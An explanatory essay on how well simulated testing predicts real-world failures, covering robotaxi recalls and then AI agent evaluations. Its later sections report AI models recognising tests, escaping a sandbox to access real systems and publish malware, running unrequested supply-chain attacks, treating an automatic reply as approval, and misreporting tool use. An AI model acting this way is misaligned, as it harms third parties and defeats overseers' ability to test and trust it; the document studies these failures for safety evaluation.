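As an interim fix, Waymo used weather restrictions and altered maps to keep the taxis away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. So the restrictions had not solved the wider problem, though some of those streets may have been too slow for the recall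 to cover.

### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Baron, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, noted before the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that the company had prepared by testing on closed courses and in simulation. Nearly two years earlier, while preparing driverless freeway trips for its employees, Waymo (2024) had also cited years of driving cars and trucks on freeways.

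The first failure listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, came five months after the public launch. One taxi on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

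The 13 entries happened on only three days. All the taxis run much the same software, so a closure that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. For estimating a failure rate, they are probably closer to three independent failures than to 13. Waymo's first recall had a similar cause. Two of its cars hit the same truck within minutes of each other in what the company called a "rare scenario", according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024).

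Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority and slow down near them. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June. But according to Rivers, its taxis had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo also stopped freeway service elsewhere and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers, apparently the whole fleet.

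The June update did not prevent further entries, but it may have made them less frequent. The public reports omit the number of roadworks that the taxis passed safely, so the change in frequency cannot be determined from them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company describing the November recalls as part of "validating and refining our technology", which implies that the public service is still part of the test.

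### The Cruise crash

The most serious of these cases involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

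Pulling over after a minor crash is a reasonable fallback because it clears the road, but it is dangerous if a person is trapped under the car. Engineers could have foreseen that scenario. It is unclear from Cruise's public account of the fault whether the company had tested it before release.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Showing that the rate was below those levels would have taken 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash, according to the zero-failure formula. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business before the cars returned to driverless service, so the software change never had a comparable test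 on the road.

### Why did the tests miss these failures?

Testing can miss a danger because nobody included the scenario, because the simulator represented it wrongly, or because the tests left out a condition that made it dangerous. The company may also have known about the danger and accepted it. Outsiders can't confidently choose between these explanations without test records that neither company has published, so the classifications below are tentative.

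| Case | Most likely explanation | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Missing combination: a stopped bus, the rule against blocking it and a new prediction method | Violations continued; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| School bus, January 2026 | Cannot be judged; the tests may have left out mistakes by remote assistants | Still under investigation |
| Flood, April 2026 | Cannot be judged; either nobody tested deep water on a fast road or Waymo accepted the risk | Taxis entered flooded streets again in May |
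| Roadworks, April and May 2026 | Cannot be judged; the conflict with other hazards suggests a missing combination | No; more entries in October and November |
| Cruise, 2023 | Missing combination: a first crash, then a person under the car | Never tested in driverless service |

Another recall in November 2026 looks like a clearer case of a missing combination of conditions. A taxi followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and the taxi was involved in a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A test with an officer in full view would not have revealed the fault. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, too recently to establish whether it works.

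No case in the table can be attributed to a faulty simulator, but the simulators may still have been inaccurate. Only Waymo would know, for example, if a simulated taxi had stopped at a row of cones and the real one had driven between them.

The repeated failures are easier to classify than the first ones because Waymo already knew about the danger and accepted the remaining risk. It decided on 30 October 2025 to correct the school-bus fault, and kept the fleet running while it made the correction, which was complete on 17 November. CBS News reports that the Austin school district then asked Waymo to stay off the roads at pick-up and drop-off times, and that Waymo refused. Waymo's safety board did consider how often human drivers pass school buses, and the company could argue that they do it too, but passengers and parents might reasonably want to know what rate the board thought acceptable.

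### Ordinary events in unusual versions

Any good list of scenarios would include roadworks, floods and school buses, and coverage measured by those labels could reach 100% for all three. The failures depended on details that the labels leave out, such as a fast road, a gap between two cones or a bus that the taxi seemed to be blocking.

This counts against the view that rare, exotic events are the main problem, but it does not refute the heavy-tail argument. A large fleet meets common events first, so faults in handling them should appear early, and faults that involve rare events may not have appeared yet. Some common events may also be rare in their details. Roadworks are common, but crews lay out each set differently, so the label can cover thousands of rare layouts. If so, correcting the software for the layouts it met in May would not necessarily protect a taxi that meets a different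 one in November.

The practical lesson is to vary ordinary scenes more thoroughly. A developer with a good world model would probably learn more from simulating ten thousand arrangements of traffic cones than from simulating another tornado. Some unusual events are also predictable, such as a citywide power cut. CBS News reports that Waymo's taxis shut down during one in San Francisco in December 2025.

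### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Waymo, with one crash from Cruise. Waymo's record may not be typical, since the company has driven much further without a human driver than its American competitors. A company may have fewer recalls because its cars are safer, because it has fewer of them or because it is less willing to report faults.

In the school-bus case, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the Austin district had counted 20 by the start of December. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the dates differ and Waymo counted only citations it had traced to this fault. The district could keep its own count because it had cameras on its buses. Nobody has equivalent cameras at flooded roads and lane closures, so outsiders have to rely more on the company for counts there.

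The threats were also fairly mild. Waymo withdraws its taxis from some of the worst conditions, so its record mainly covers hazards it chose to face. The taxis met almost no adversaries. According to The Independent, a crowd in San Francisco smashed the windows of a Waymo taxi and set it on fire in February 2024, but did not try to exploit its driving software. None of the recalls described here involved anyone trying to deceive the sensors or trigger a fallback, so the fleet's record provides hardly any evidence about how well its developers predicted deliberate attacks.

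## Do simulated tests predict how AI agents behave in real software environments?

Developers of AI agents also have to predict from simulation how their systems will behave in service. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can use to read email, edit files or run commands. The model writes a request, a tool carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result before writing its next request. Testers simulate this loop with imitation tools, users, files and networks.

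Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent that handles refunds would pay a stranger who claims to be a customer. Testers could give the agent a copy of the payment program with invented accounts, running in a sandbox (an environment cut off from other systems). They could instead write fixed replies for an imitation program, but this fails when the agent makes a request they did not foresee. They could also use a second language model to simulate the payment program and a third to simulate the stranger. A model can respond to any request, but its responses may contradict one another. For example, it might confirm that the agent has cancelled a refund and later list that refund as paid.

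Simulated tests have predicted reasonably well how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary conversations. There is less evidence for agents, and very little for actions that are both rare and serious.

### Tools played by a model

Using a language model to simulate an agent's tools goes back to ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model generated the tools' replies, and another judged whether the agent had done something risky. Human reviewers checked the simulated runs and judged that 68.8% of the failures would also be failures in reality, so almost a third were false alarms. Reviewing these failures cannot show how many real failures the simulation missed.

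In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a more elaborate version for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They started from about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the agent. A newer model took over partway through each session, and another model played the tools. Letting the newer model use the real tools could have caused the harm that the test was meant to predict, such as a leak of private data. The model that played the tools had four aids:

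- the original session, so that it could return the same result to the same request;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a database of past requests and results from other sessions;
- access to network services that allowed it to read data but not change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a judging model two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated. The model picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Random guessing would produce 50%. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this judge, so another judge might tell the endings apart more easily. A simulated ending could also pass as real and still get an important detail wrong, such as whether a deletion succeeds.

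A more direct check was to rerun the sessions with the same model that had produced them. The rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the recordings. This is encouraging, but a new model may act differently from the old one, and the original session then gives the simulator less information. Testers of driving software face the same problem when a car leaves its recorded path.

### Predictions checked against real use

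Williams and colleagues also compared predictions with what happened after release, using ChatGPT conversations instead of coding sessions. They removed the last reply from conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write another. A grading model then counted each type of misbehaviour, and they used its rate as the forecast. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

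The main test covered 20 types of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method after the model's release. Across this release and two earlier ones, forecasts and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

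The forecasts were especially useful when behaviour changed. In 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right seven times. But compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 types and no better overall. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was often close to correct.

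The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which removed any difference in what users were asking. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies differently from ChatGPT, which they have since corrected.

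Outside researchers cannot use private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for recent OpenAI models, made from about 100,000 of these conversations, were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For six types of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other types. Old conversations contain few of the long tasks in which an agent could misbehave in these ways.

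Both studies used the same grader before and after release. Any misbehaviour it consistently overlooks would be missing from both the forecast and the real rate, and the two would still agree.

### Models that recognise a test

A driving program can behave differently in simulation because the images differ from real ones. A language model may also change its behaviour because it identifies a situation as a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of tests a model recognised as tests rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

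Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. They also checked whether the original model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, and whether it considered how someone might grade or monitor the result.

| Source of the records | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned being tested | Reasoning considered grading or monitoring |
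|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and tests for reward hacking check whether it gets a good score without doing the task properly. The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Simulated deployment avoids most of these clues because its conversations began with real users.

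Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of the runs it does not recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 4.0%, which is a tolerable error. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.05%, a hundredth of the rate in real use. Real effects are unlikely to be this clear-cut, but Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment.

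Testers cannot solve the problem by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test. GPT-5.2 could identify almost all the scheming tests when asked, but its reasoning mentioned being tested in only about a quarter of them. It may have recognised other tests without mentioning it.

Removing the clues that an agent is being tested is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite the institute's precautions. The agent also inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Poor simulation can supply clues too. A reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions tool errors as one thing that can lead a model to write about being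 tested.

### Simulated networks with real connections

Unlike a simulated car, an AI agent in a simulated network can do real damage if the network is connected to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

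Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were given a fictional target to break into and told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open. The models treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

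The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four of its runs, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

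Detecting a test can therefore bias its results in either direction. A model may behave better because it detects the test, or attack more freely because it treats the victims as imaginary. In the second case, the model could attack more often in simulation than in real use. It could also mistake a real network for a simulated one after release, as these models did.

Testers sometimes connect a simulated environment to the internet deliberately. According to OpenAI, AISI left internet access on in a separate series of tests so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models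 hacking during testing* (2026), 17 of the actions came from Mythos and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, and all were part of a few connected behaviours. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Anthropic concludes that testers should check every route to the internet before a test, monitor the runs as they happen, and tell the model which systems are in scope. These precautions make tests safer, but cutting off the internet also makes them less realistic. That trade-off seems reasonable when testers have switched off a model's usual safeguards.

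### An unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs

In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a security test to carry out. AISI ran them before the model's release, without live systems and with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate programs that normally block harmful requests and actions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

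AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, so the attack rate depends partly on the simulation's automatic replies.

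OpenAI's own simulation ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600 and one in 740. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

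Both results can be correct because they answer different questions. OpenAI measured how often the models misbehaved in a sample of ordinary work. AISI measured how often they attacked once they were in a situation that could lead to an attack. To turn AISI's figure into a rate for real use, somebody would need two more numbers:

attacks per task = share of tasks that create such a situation × chance of an attack in that situation × chance that the safeguards fail to stop it.

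Suppose one task in 100,000 creates such a situation and the safeguards miss one attack in ten. In a billion tasks, about 290 attacks would get past the safeguards at AISI's rate of 29.2%, and about 63 at Sol's 6.3%. If such situations were a hundred times rarer, both totals would be a hundred times smaller. AISI measured only how often the model attacks in such a situation. That rate could also change if the model recognised that it was in a simulation, which the institute considers the main limitation of its results.

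The 29.2% result still shows that Astra can carry out such an attack without being asked, and that clearer instructions do not reliably prevent it. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt one outside a simulation. That possibility would justify monitoring and restricting the agent, even though nobody can say how often it would do so.

### What an agent can do

Testers also use simulated networks to measure what an agent can do when asked to attack. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

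By the zero-failure formula, 12 successes in 12 runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. The larger uncertainty is how closely Zero Energy resembles a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences that made the task easier. No security team was watching, one of Windows' protections was off, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services they should have had to work towards. The network also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment most companies keep, and these might make a real attack easier or harder.

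The test may also have underestimated the models. AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve their results. So the success rate cannot be applied to real companies, but it does show that at least one hardened network did not stop these models.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A model that answers billions of requests could misbehave many times in a way that never appeared in testing. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could help with such failures.

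*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. A language model's replies vary between attempts, so even a query that it nearly always answers safely has some probability of producing a harmful reply. The researchers estimate this probability for each test query, either by generating many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test.

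The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. First, the researchers convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample approach one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, so the highest score among n queries should rise linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

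Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest has a 0.1% chance. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93. If the testers draw the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.29 to the score:

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful reply to the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
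| 1,000 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The model could produce a harmful reply even if no single query is very risky. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk and the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen level.

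The method was tested mainly on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on them may release an unsafe model.

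The researchers also forecast choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of about five percentage points. But the model only answered multiple-choice questions about these situations, and it might act differently as an agent with real tools.

The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. That may hold for ordinary users over a short period, but an attacker can read the model's replies and adjust the next attempt, a case Jones and colleagues did not test. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test. They checked this only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and a product with billions of queries would need a much longer extrapolation. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual query can change the forecast considerably.

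Cost is a further obstacle to testing agents. Generating 100 short replies to each of 1,000 queries is affordable, but an agent's task can take hours. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168 a run, and at that price 100,000 runs would cost about $17 million. Testers could save money by dropping tasks that look safe early on, as Jones and colleagues suggest for queries, but they would still need to repeat the dangerous ones many times.

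Testers also have to name a behaviour before they can forecast how often it will occur. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit to search simulated replies for types of behaviour that nobody had listed, and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that when employees tried out a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring access.
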